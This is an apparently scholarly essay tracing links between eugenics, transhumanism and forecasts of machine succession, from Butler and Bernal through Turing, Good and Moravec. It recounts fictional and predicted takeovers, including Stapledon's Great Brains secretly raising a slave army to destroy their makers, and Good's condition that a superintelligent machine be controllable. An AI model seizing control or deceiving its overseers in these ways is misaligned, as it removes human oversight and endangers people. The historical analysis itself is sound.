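J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer in his twenties, thought Haldane too cautious. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he wrote that eugenists might produce beautiful, healthy people who lived to 120, but they would still belong to the same species. Altering heredity, which he called Haldane's favourite method, might create new varieties, as breeders had done with dogs and goldfish, but it was slow and would always be limited by what flesh and blood could do. Bernal preferred surgery. He thought only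 the brain really mattered, and that a civilised worker's limbs were parasites that used up nine-tenths of the energy in his food.

In what Bernal called a fable, a person starts life in one of Haldane's ectogenetic factories and spends 60 to 120 years on dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons then move the brain into a short cylinder, where a machine supplies it with blood, and join its nerves to telescopes, radio receivers and mechanical limbs. Because nerve signals are electrical, surgeons could also connect brains to one another by wire or radio. Permanently connected brains would form a compound mind. Older members would add their memories to a common stock before they died, and younger brains would replace them, so the mind could outlive all its members. Eventually synthetic parts would replace the brain cells themselves, and Bernal thought this need not interrupt consciousness. Such beings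 would live mostly in space, where "containing no organic material at all" would be a growing advantage.

The critical note *new man* calls this balderdash. Ordinary people could operate the same machinery, and a brain in a box is still the same brain, so it is unclear why it should think better. It might well think worse, because brains evolved together with bodies, and a fever disturbs both. Bernal had conceded that a transformed man might at first perform worse than a healthy one, though he would be better off than a dead one. But he asserted without argument that the body must sooner or later become the limiting factor. The objection has less force against the compound mind, since connecting brains would add something that no single brain has.

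Bernal thought it more likely that humanity would split than that everyone would change. Scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would transform themselves, while psychological techniques kept the rest docile and happy. Science's need to recruit talent from the whole population and scientists' loyalty to other people stood in the way, but he expected both to weaken. If the two kinds could not share a planet, the better organised would reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. Or the transformed might move into space and leave the Earth as "a human zoo", so well run that its inhabitants would not realise anyone was observing them. Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He wrote that the scientists could be seen as leaving humanity behind, or as "the humanity that counts" moving on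 without those who were too stupid or too stubborn to change.

This is a forecast of replacement, and it draws partly on eugenics. Bernal started from the eugenists' perfect man and named Haldane as a source. He ranked people by intellect, as the eugenists did, but went further than Galton, whose lower caste was only to have fewer children.

### Stapledon's Great Brains

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over two billion years. The third species tries to make a super-brain by selective breeding and by altering the fertilised egg, the growing body and the hereditary material in germ cells. The first success is a brain twelve feet across with a vestigial body, which goes mad from pain and dies after four years. Four centuries later the experimenters grow a brain through the pigeon-holes of a concrete turret forty feet wide, kept alive by electric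 pumps and fans. It takes nearly fifty years to reach the level of a bright adolescent, and ten more to learn everything its makers know. It has immense curiosity but no capacity for affection. It begins to offer solutions to social problems for its own amusement. People follow its advice more and more, until it becomes their autocrat.

After three thousand years this brain has ten thousand others made from its own cells, and the species that created them gradually becomes their serfs. When the Great Brains demand more work and order the slaughter of all useless animals, the serfs rebel, knowing that they need only cut the power cables or stop delivering food. But the Great Brains have secretly bred a race of telepathically controlled slaves, and they use this army to destroy their makers, except for a few whom they keep in cages for experiments.

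After their victory, the Great Brains come no closer to understanding the universe. They gradually learn from their captives that people see the value of love, art and bodily activity as clearly as the Brains see the value of knowledge. They conclude that their own insight into values is defective because they have too little body and too little of the lower brain. They cannot repair this in themselves, so they design a more balanced species to supplant them.

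Many later warnings about AI share this plot, in which people build an intellect to advise them, come to depend on it and then lose control of it. The Great Brains, however, are flesh, grown from a human egg, and are the novel's fourth human species. Stapledon called the book an essay in myth creation, so it is not evidence that he expected any of this to happen. It does show that a writer familiar with eugenic hopes could reject their central assumption, since he considered his most intelligent species far from the best. The Great Brains resemble Bernal's brains in cylinders closely enough that Stapledon may have borrowed them.

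### Reform eugenics

Earlier eugenicists treated social position as a sign of hereditary worth. In *Mendelism*, an early genetics textbook, R. C. Punnett wrote that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea". He meant that schooling might improve a person but not that person's descendants. On this view, the poor were poor because of their heredity, and helping them only encouraged them to have more children.

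Haldane and Huxley had learned a different biology at Oxford, where their teachers treated an animal's traits as products of heredity and development acting together, according to *Helping to Bridge the Gap Between Genetics and Development* (Bernhardt-Radu, 2025). *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) traces Haldane's objections to class prejudice back to the same teaching. In a 1924 essay, Haldane complained that many members of the Eugenics Education Society opposed measures to help poor children at the expense of the rich. He called this "a curious policy to combat evils due to economic inequality by perpetuating that inequality". The biologist Lancelot Hogben was harsher, and listed ancestor worship, antisemitism and snobbery among the eugenics movement's attractions.

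Historians call the alternative "reform eugenics". Its supporters, mostly on the left, argued that nobody could tell which differences between classes or races were hereditary while some children grew up hungry and others did not. They believed society had to give everyone similar conditions before it could identify individuals with exceptional genes and encourage them to have more children.

There was a genetic argument for this order as well as a moral one. Heritability rises as environments become more alike, which makes selection more effective. If greater equality raised the heritability of a trait from 0.3 to 0.6, parents 10 points above average would have children averaging 6 points above it instead of 3. A reform eugenist could therefore want equality partly because it would make inherited differences easier to see.

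The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, made this argument at a eugenics congress in New York in 1932, telling the delegates that eugenics could not work under capitalism. The next year he moved to the Soviet Union, and in *Out of the Night* (1935) he proposed that women should volunteer to be artificially inseminated with sperm from outstanding men. He thought that within a century or two most people could have the innate quality of men such as Newton, Beethoven, Lenin and Marx.

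Regression to the mean makes this harder than it sounds. Suppose every mother is average and every donor has an IQ of 145. Their average IQ is then 22.5 points above the population's, and with a heritability of 0.5 their children gain about 11 points. Donors with the same IQ would add only about 8 more points in the next generation. Muller's plan therefore depended on repeating the selection for many generations, with increasingly able donors. He sent the book to Stalin in 1936, but Stalin did not take up the idea. Muller left the Soviet Union the following year.

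In August 1939, days before war broke out, geneticists from many countries met in Edinburgh. An American news service had asked how the world's population could most effectively be improved genetically, and Muller drafted a reply that became known as the Geneticists' Manifesto. Haldane, Huxley and Hogben signed it. The manifesto said that nobody could validly compare people's intrinsic worth unless everyone had roughly equal opportunities. It called for an end to race prejudice, economic security for parents and access to birth control. After these changes, it said, people could begin to select for health, for intelligence, and for fellow-feeling over the qualities that bring personal success. It predicted that within a fairly small number of generations everyone might regard genius as a birthright, and that even this would be only a stage in further progress.

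Critics say the reformers postponed the ranking of people but did not abandon it. The historian Diane Paul, whose work Aylward and colleagues discuss, argued that left-wing scientists objected to a eugenics that served the existing social order, not to eugenics as such. The manifesto's wording supports her, because it sets out when comparisons of intrinsic worth become valid and does not deny that such worth exists. A defender could answer that parents who hope for a healthy child are not judging people who are ill. That is a fair reply when the aim is to prevent disease, but it fits Muller's scheme less well, because someone has to decide which men are outstanding. His own choices changed with the times, and after the war he dropped Lenin and Marx from his lists.

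C. S. Lewis raised a different objection in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity taking charge of its own nature means some people deciding what others will be, and one generation deciding for all later ones. An equal society would still have this problem, because the people most affected by the selection don't yet exist and cannot vote.

### Julian Huxley's eugenics

Julian Huxley, a zoologist and the elder brother of the novelist Aldous, supported eugenics for most of his life. In June 1924 he argued for it in *Eugenics and heredity*, an article in the left-wing weekly *New Statesman*. Aylward and colleagues report that in 1927 he and four others signed a letter inviting members of the Genetical Society to join the Eugenics Society, which wanted geneticists to back a bill to legalise sterilisation of the "mentally unfit".

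His views on race changed more. After visiting the United States in 1924, he wrote that black Americans were by nature mentally different from white people. But in *We Europeans* (1935), written with the anthropologist A. C. Haddon, he attacked Nazi race doctrine and proposed using "ethnic group" instead of "race" for human populations. He repeated the attack in his 1936 Galton Lecture to the Eugenics Society, published as *Eugenics and Society*, calling Nordic supremacy a myth and pointing out that "Aryan" describes speakers of a type of language and can have no genetic meaning.

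In the same lecture, Huxley still predicted that eugenics would inevitably become "part of the religion of the future". He noted that social classes differed on average in height, physique and intelligence, but would not attribute the differences to inheritance while their environments also differed. Yet he wanted to identify "genetically inferior stocks" and to make superior ones reproduce faster, and said that neither was possible without changing the social system.

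Huxley worked out what eugenics would have to mean if one took capitalism and its classes as permanent. He concluded that the lowest classes, which he described as only "allegedly" less well endowed, should not have too easy access to relief or hospital treatment, and that long unemployment should be a ground for sterilisation. Critics often quote this conclusion, but he used it to argue for changing society, so it is poor evidence of what he wanted done. The line about inferior stocks is better evidence, because there he was speaking for himself.

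In 1946, shortly before he became the first director-general of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, Huxley wrote a pamphlet on its purpose and philosophy. He admitted that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but he wanted UNESCO to see that experts studied the question carefully and that the public understood it, so "that much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable". He wrote this knowing what the Nazis had done. UNESCO's governing members were uneasy about the pamphlet, which was published as a statement of his personal views.

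### The word and the essay

Julian Huxley, often credited with coining "transhumanism" in 1957, had used it in a lecture in 1951, and others had used it before him. Dante invented an Italian verb, *trasumanar*, for passing beyond the human in Paradise. The historians Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak found "transhumanism" in a 1940 paper by the Canadian lawyer W. D. Lighthall, who applied it to the teaching of St Paul. Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti traced the French *transhumanisme* to the engineer Jean Coutrot in the late 1930s. Aldous Huxley took part in Coutrot's study group on human problems, so Julian could have learned the word from his brother. The religious uses show that the word itself did not originate in eugenics.

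Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* opens his collection *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). In it he argues that the universe is becoming conscious of itself through human beings, and that humanity is now "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". Humanity did not choose this role and cannot refuse it, since whatever people do will affect the future of life on Earth. In his view, their task is to realise human possibilities as fully as they can. He argues that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity, and that science has shown hunger and disease are not inevitable, so people will come to demand fulfilment as they already demand health. He ends by giving the name "transhumanism" to the belief that the whole species can transcend itself, which he defines as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He predicts an existence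 as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man.

The means Huxley recommends are education, self-education, better towns and techniques of spiritual development. He observes that ordinary people can learn to paint and to enjoy mathematics if taught properly. The essay does not mention eugenics, genes or selective breeding. Huxley comes closest when he writes that we must aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity", and that this requires a policy to check population growth. Readers who knew his other work could reasonably suspect that "quality" included genetic quality, but in the essay the clause supports birth control.

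Two years later Huxley became president of the Eugenics Society, a post he held until 1962. That June he gave a second Galton Lecture, *Eugenics in evolutionary perspective*, in which he supported Muller's plan for artificial insemination from chosen donors. In November he spoke at a London symposium, *Man and His Future*, to which Muller and Haldane also contributed. He said "Our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", meaning that it was lowering the genetic quality of the population, and called for new techniques of human reproduction to reverse the trend.

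### How close the connection is

The theologian Oliver Dürr quotes these remarks in an article also called *Transhumanism*, and concludes that transhumanism is "just eugenics in a new guise". The evidence for a connection is very good. Huxley, who made the word "transhumanism" known in English, was president of the Eugenics Society within two years of publishing the essay. In 1962 he reused Galton's argument of 1869, including the premise that civilisation had relaxed natural selection. He described both eugenics and transhumanism as humanity taking charge of its own evolution.

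"Just" is too strong, because someone could accept every recommendation in the 1957 essay and oppose eugenics entirely. Dürr himself notes that Huxley rejected coercion. The general idea of surpassing human limits also has other possible sources that are at least as plausible. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, reports that transhumanists usually describe themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment. He cites the Marquis de Condorcet, who asked in the 1790s, nearly thirty years before Galton was born, whether the improvement of the human race might have no limit. Thomas is a critic too, but his criticisms don't depend on Huxley's membership in the Eugenics Society. His main complaint is that transhumanists revere technology as an instrument and pay too little attention to the capitalist society in which it develops. He adds that the notion of enhancement largely depends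 on a hierarchical outlook.

The connection between these authors and AI succession is much weaker, because none of them predicted that machines without human ancestors would take over. Haldane came closest. Near the start of *Daedalus* he asked whether Samuel Butler's "even more horrible vision", in which machines oust man from the mastery of the planet, was correct. He hoped a survey of science might shed some light on the question, but he turned mainly to biology and never answered it. Muller and the signatories of the manifesto were writing about children, and Huxley's transhumanism required man to remain man.

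Bernal expected beings with no organic parts to leave humanity behind, but each would have been continuous with human minds. He also considered artificial life made from scratch, and wrote that people would use it to assist them and let it evolve freely only in experiments.

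## Machines as successors to humans, from Butler to Good, 1863–1965

The idea that machines will succeed humans, which Haldane called horrible, came from Samuel Butler, who published it in 1863. That was two years before Galton's first article on breeding people and twenty years before he coined the word "eugenics", so the idea did not begin with the eugenics movement. Later believers could still have reached it through eugenics, and finding out requires looking at how each writer argued and whom he had read.

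### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Butler was 27 and kept sheep in New Zealand. He had been reading *On the Origin of Species* and wrote a dialogue about it, later collected in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch that he signed "Cellarius", he treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He wrote that they all descended from the lever and had advanced with "gigantic strides" compared with animals and plants. Engineers were giving them more and more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

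Butler concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would end up as the machines' domestic animals. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people generally treat horses and dogs, because the machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He thought people would probably be better off domesticated than in their present wild state.

Butler applied Darwin's account of artificial selection to machines. Machines differ, people copy the ones that work best, and the copies differ again. Nobody has to intend to create a race of masters, since each owner is only choosing the better engine. A copy also keeps all of its model's advantage, whereas the children of tall parents inherit only part of their parents' extra height. In the breeder's equation, a copied design has a heritability of 1. Butler did not put it this way, but this is a good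 reason to expect machines to improve faster than anything that breeds.

Butler thought it was only a question of time before machines supplanted humans, and that no truly philosophic mind could doubt it. He then urged people to prevent this by destroying every machine at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he replied that human servitude must already have begun. His claim of inevitability therefore rests on human dependence, because machines can prevail without outwitting anyone as long as their owners always have a reason to keep them running.

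In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler expanded the letter into three chapters called "The Book of the Machines". The book's imaginary author argues that machines have a reproductive system even though they need people to reproduce, just as red clover has one even though it needs bumblebees. The argument alarms the Erewhonians so much that they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

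It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed. He was a satirist, and in 1865 he published another newspaper piece, *Lucubratio Ebria*, in which machines are extra limbs that improve the people who use them. *Erewhon* also includes that view, as a rival author's reply. The view is close to what transhumanists later argued, so Butler had described machines that replace people and machines that enhance them before the word "eugenics" existed.

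### Turing's forecast

In about 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He asked his audience to assume that thinking machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought the fear was probably mistaken, since people would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. He said the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

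A machine that never dies and learns from other machines may well become cleverer than any person, as Turing forecast, but he did not explain why it would then take control. In Butler's version, machines gain control because humans come to depend on them, and Turing may have cited him for that reason. Either way, the citation is strong evidence that Turing's idea descends from Butler's, because he named Butler specifically for the claim that machines would take control. He had also listed the machine chapters of *Erewhon* in the bibliography of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

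In his 1950 paper, Turing compared building machines to evolution. He proposed making a simple "child machine" and educating it. Experimenters would try many such machines. A machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped this would be quicker than evolution, since an experimenter who found a weakness could think of a change to correct it.

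### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine that learns from its own games can come to play better than its designer, because it receives information the designer never had. He was answering an old objection to forecasts like Turing's, that a machine does only what its designer made it do and so can never surpass the designer. Ashby noticed that the objection has the same form as the argument from design for God's existence, which assumes that nothing can contain more design than its maker put in. His answer is much like Darwin's explanation of how variation and selection produce design in living things.

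Ashby (1956) began *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* by reproducing David Wechsler's curve of adult IQ scores. He noted that none were above 200 and inferred that human intellect is as limited as human muscle. He therefore saw no use in looking for another Napoleon or Archimedes to solve society's problems. The Romans, he supposed, must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but "such plans were misdirected", because the great gain in power came from James Watt's turn to steam. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower available, while his own muscles provide about a tenth of one horsepower. Ashby wrote that a brain-worker with an amplifier of the same ratio could bring an IQ of a million to his problems.

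The ratio of 1,000 to 0.1 is 10,000, and multiplying an average IQ of 100 by that gives a million. But an IQ is only a position in a population, so multiplying it is meaningless. The empty right-hand side of the curve is not evidence of a limit either, because the scale's makers designed it so that almost nobody could score 200, however clever people were. A score of 200 is 6⅔ standard deviations above the average, which on a bell curve means about one person in 76 billion, and the world had fewer than three billion people in 1956.

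This doesn't undermine Ashby's main argument, because he dropped IQ within a page. He defined intelligence by what it achieves, which is selecting a right answer from many possible ones, and declined to ask what it really is. He supported this with items from Lewis Terman's revision of Binet's test. In one, a child who has seen a toy dog disappear under a cover must pick the right word out of all the words the child might say. *Intelligence*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, contrasts Ashby's definition with the word's older meaning, an innate general ability.

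Unlike IQ, selection has a true zero and a unit, the bit. Choosing one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. In Ashby's example, a man who knows two plumbers decides which one to telephone, a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. The man's small selection has led to a much larger one, so it makes sense to speak of amplification.

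To build an amplifier, Ashby proposed joining a source of random variation to a device that rejects whatever fails a test. He argued that producing ideas is easy, because a doodling child or the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air will in time spell out any equation. Genius, in his view, lies in throwing away everything else. He had already built a small machine that worked this way, the homeostat. Its four connected boxes kept changing their settings, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until four needles came to rest in the middle. Ashby had not worked out in advance which settings would achieve this.

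Ashby wanted to do the same for society. The designer would set some conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and the machine would keep altering the economy until they were met. Under the headline "Intelligence Amplifier", *Time* magazine compared such a machine to a bulldozer's engine under a driver's control. But the designer of Ashby's machine would choose only the goal, leaving the machine to find the means. A permanent curfew might satisfy the condition on crime, and the design would allow it unless someone had thought to exclude it. Ashby did not discuss this problem, and he did not predict that machines would take over.

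He spent much of the paper on whether the search would ever end. If a problem has 1,000 parts with 100 options each, a machine that must test whole combinations has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to get through, too many at any speed. If it can settle each part separately, it has only 100,000 options to test, which at one a second takes a little over a day. Ashby thought most real problems fell in between. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), he added that neither people nor computers can select better than chance without receiving and processing information, so more processing doesn't help a machine whose data don't contain the answer.

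### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war. In a lecture to IBM researchers in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined a $100 million machine that could design a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, he said, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

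Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the full argument in a single paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
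5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first two steps of Good's argument are a definition and a fact. The third is less secure. Good's machine surpasses any one person, but thousands of people, helped by earlier machines, would have designed it, so it would have to outperform all of them together to improve on their work. Enough copies of the machine might do that, though Good expected the first one to be extremely expensive.

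The fourth step depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose a machine's first redesign lets it produce ten more designs a year. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and total no more than 20. If each adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, the first ten redesigns add about 260, and the gains keep growing. Good assumed something like the second case without arguing for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who takes Good's conclusion seriously, calls this relationship the returns on cognitive reinvestment and treats it as the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Ashby's limit also applies, because a designer has to find out whether its designs work. A machine that must build chips and wait for test results cannot improve faster than the results arrive.

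People often leave out the condition in the fifth step. The selection of Good's sayings at organism.earth ends the sentence at "ever make", which makes a conditional forecast unconditional. The condition is also odd, since Good expects the machine to tell people how to control it. They could rely on its advice only if it were already honest and willing to help, and much of the reason for controlling it would be to make it so.

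Good still wanted to build the machine, and began his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. Citing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million. On those figures, the project would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But Good also wrote that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant. If the machine might do as much harm as good, multiplying its value by a million does not help decide whether to build it.

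Good later changed his mind. In autobiographical notes of 1998, which the journalist James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". By then he thought that international competition would make a machine takeover inevitable, and he plainly did not welcome it.

### Does intelligence have to be one quantity?

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not assume that intelligence is a single measurable quantity. It covers each intellectual activity separately, so a machine could meet it with many unrelated skills. Matthew Fox's adaptation in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which requires a machine to match people in many or all of their intellectual activities, doesn't need a score either. Good wrote that the strengths of machines were speed and accuracy in routine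 calculation, while people's strength was imagination.

Good's argument first treats intelligence as a single quantity in its fourth step, where "intelligence" explodes and human intelligence falls behind, as if both were points on one line. The assumption is clearer in his reply to the engineer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if people could build such a machine at all, they could probably get ultraintelligence "at double the cost", as if intelligence could be bought in larger amounts.

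Good's argument still works if intelligence consists of many separate abilities, because only the ability to design machines has to keep improving from one machine to the next. A machine with only that ability could start the process and then design other machines to write poetry or run companies. In that respect, the argument requires less than Good assumed, since nobody would first have to build a machine that surpasses people at everything.

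One difficulty for Good's argument is that designing machines involves many tasks. If machines did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, progress would be only ten times faster. An intelligence explosion requires machines to take over every task that would otherwise hold up the rest. Something like g would help Good's argument most here, because improving a single general ability behind all the tasks would improve performance on all of them. But Spearman found g in the differences between human beings, and it does not follow that a machine's abilities rise together. The computers of Good's day, for example, calculated far better than any person but could hardly recognise a face.

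### What these writers took from eugenics and intelligence testing

Ashby drew on intelligence testing, citing Wechsler and Terman and giving the supposed ceiling on human IQ as his reason for building machines. His 1956 paper does not mention eugenics. He came closest in the remark about breeding slaves, where he dismissed selective breeding as the wrong way to get more power. He also cited a textbook on animal improvement, for the point that breeders make faster progress when small changes in genes produce small changes in the animal. In the 1930s he had worked as a psychiatrist among patients then classed as mental defectives, and had published research on their brains. Eugenicists took a great interest in such patients, but Ashby's work with them does not show that he shared their aims.

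Good's 1959 lecture doesn't mention eugenics or IQ. He used the phrase "general intelligence" once, in saying that removing part of the brain tends to reduce it. Galton, Spearman, Terman and Wechsler are absent from the reference list of his 1965 paper, which includes only works he mentioned in it. The list includes a piece on pattern recognition by Victor Serebriakoff, who ran Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. It also includes Good's article on estimating how common different species are, published in *Biometrika*, a journal that Galton helped to found. Such links are easy to find between any two British statisticians, and neither of these involved an argument about breeding.

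Good's reasoning in his 1959 lecture resembles Galton's more closely. Good argued that people might build a brain faster than nature had, because natural evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind" whereas people can direct artificial selection intelligently. Galton had recommended eugenics in 1904 by arguing that what nature does blindly, slowly and ruthlessly, man may do providently, quickly and kindly. Good applied the same reasoning to machines. Both men could have got it from Darwin's contrast between nature and pigeon breeders. Good also discussed identical twins and fingerprints, two of Galton's favourite subjects, but drew a conclusion Galton would have disliked. Since even identical twins have different fingerprints, Good thought it reasonable to suppose that the fine structure of the brain at birth was largely a matter of chance.

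In *Erewhon*, Butler satirises something like eugenics. The Erewhonians treat illness as a crime, and a judge sentences a man with consumption to hard labour for life, partly to prevent him from fathering children.

The evidence connecting Butler to Good is also weak in places. Turing cited Butler, but Good's 1965 reference list contains neither of them, and for the intelligence explosion Good cited only three earlier pieces of his own. Good likely got part of the idea from Turing, since the two had worked together, but the evidence for this is their personal acquaintance. Good cited Ashby for a book about the brain, not for the intelligence amplifier. Good may have taken his central metaphor from nuclear physics. He wrote that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near "the critical size", and Turing had asked in 1950 whether minds and machines might have a critical size,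 as an atomic pile does.

Even so, these four writers could predict from Darwin's theory and the study of computers that machines would overtake people, and perhaps rule them. None of them used Galton's premise that civilisation has relaxed natural selection, and only Ashby relied on IQ, in a passage his argument doesn't need. None said that machines would deserve to rule because they were more intelligent. Butler came closest when he imagined machines superior to people in self-control and free of evil passions, but he went on to recommend destroying them. If eugenics or intelligence testing shaped the modern belief in AI succession, their influence most likely lies in what later writers added to this prediction, especially the judgement that a more intelligent successor would be a better one.

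## Transhumanist organisations and the idea of machine descendants, 1972–2005

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that people should welcome machine successors as their children. By then a few writers had revived the hope of improving human beings, but by means other than selective breeding.

### Improving people who are already alive

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, started the cryonics movement in the 1960s by proposing to freeze the dead until medicine could revive them. In *Man into Superman* (1972) he considered what revived people might turn themselves into, and said he intended to become an immortal superman himself. Galton and Muller had hoped to produce better children over generations by having somebody choose the parents, whereas Ettinger's readers wanted to improve themselves. They needed only to stay alive or be preserved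 by freezing until the technology arrived, and nobody had to judge anyone else unfit to breed.

The Iranian-American writer F. M. Esfandiary published the manifesto *Up-Wingers* in 1973, arguing that the division between left and right was out of date. He later renamed himself FM-2030, after the year he hoped to turn 100, but he died in 2000, and a cryonics company preserved his body. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he described the transhuman as a transitional human, whose signs included artificial body parts, test-tube reproduction, constant travel and a lack of religious belief. Thomas reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a stricter test, under which a transhuman must have at least one capacity that significantly exceeds anything humans can now do.

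Thomas also describes a split between transhumanists who want to extend life by altering the body and those who want to move the mind into a computer. Moravec made the best-known case for the latter.

### Moravec's date for human-level machines

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), and in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from it, Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain from that of the retina, the part of the nervous system that scientists understood best:

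1. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting about ten results a second.
2. A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.
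4. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since about 1900. A typical desk computer was a million times too slow, so it would catch up after two such falls, or forty years.

That gives a date of about 2028. The compromise in the third step has little effect on the date, though it looks arbitrary. When costs fall a thousandfold in twenty years, they fall tenfold in under seven, so using the ratio of neurons instead would move the date to about 2021, and using the ratio of volumes would move it to about 2035. Moravec later raised his estimate tenfold, to 100 trillion instructions a second. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) gives this higher figure and says that robots with such brains will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. But in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he still expected the hardware to be available in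 cheap machines in the 2020s.

The estimate covers only hardware. For the software, Moravec expected engineers to retrace the evolution of animals. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and thought that a thousandfold increase in computing power would make reptile-like machines possible. He thought that artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells, were best suited to the simple learning that slugs can do. The AI systems that people now compare with human minds are built on neural networks.

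In a 2026 interview with Dan Kagan-Kans of *New York* magazine, which Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) summarises, Moravec admitted that this had surprised him and said that progress was more or less on schedule. Kagan-Kans thought the method crude, because computing power had not grown as steadily as Moravec assumed in his graph, but he called Moravec's emphasis on computing power brilliant. The forecast may turn out to be close, but Moravec based it partly on an approach that engineers did not follow.

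### Why Moravec rejected better humans

In *After Life*, Moravec asked how people could keep up with ultra-intelligent machines. He did not want to spend a long life "staring stupidly" at them while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. He first considered genetic engineering, which people could use to design successive generations with better brains. But their descendants would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures, and their neurons would still switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He concluded that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", and that only "human chauvinists" would see any advantage in one.

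Moravec's argument connects the programme of improving humans with the prediction of machine takeover. He considered the eugenicists' goal, abler people in later generations, and judged it by what the resulting beings could do. Anyone who judges solely by ability has no reason to prefer a human to a machine that can do more. Bernal had taken the same step in 1929, when he dismissed the eugenists' perfect man as still the same species. But Moravec shared only the standard of ability with Galton. He did not use Galton's argument about relaxed natural selection, and his reasons for rejecting biology came from materials science and electronics.

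His own solution was to move the mind out of the brain. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates the tissue. The patient can press a button that substitutes the simulation's signals for the tissue's, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then connects the simulation permanently, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. By the time the skull is empty, the mind is running on the computer, and the body dies.

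The procedure is gradual so that there is no moment at which the patient seems to die. But a perfect simulation would report noticing no difference even if the patient had died, so the button cannot show that the patient survived. Moravec also expected uploaded people to copy themselves, exchange memories and replace their own talents with better ones, until they remembered mostly other people's experiences. Even if the patient survives the surgery, they gradually dissolve into a larger mind. Moravec acknowledged this, writing that life, death and identity would lose their present meaning.

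### Machines as heirs

Moravec saw uploading as an option for people who wished to join in, but he did not think the future depended on them. In passages that organism.earth reprints in *All quotes from Hans Moravec's* *Mind Children*, he argued that humans already inherit a growing stock of culture as well as their genes. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. DNA would then be "out of a job", and humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec called this a genetic takeover, a term from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that DNA displaced an earlier form of heredity based on clay crystals.

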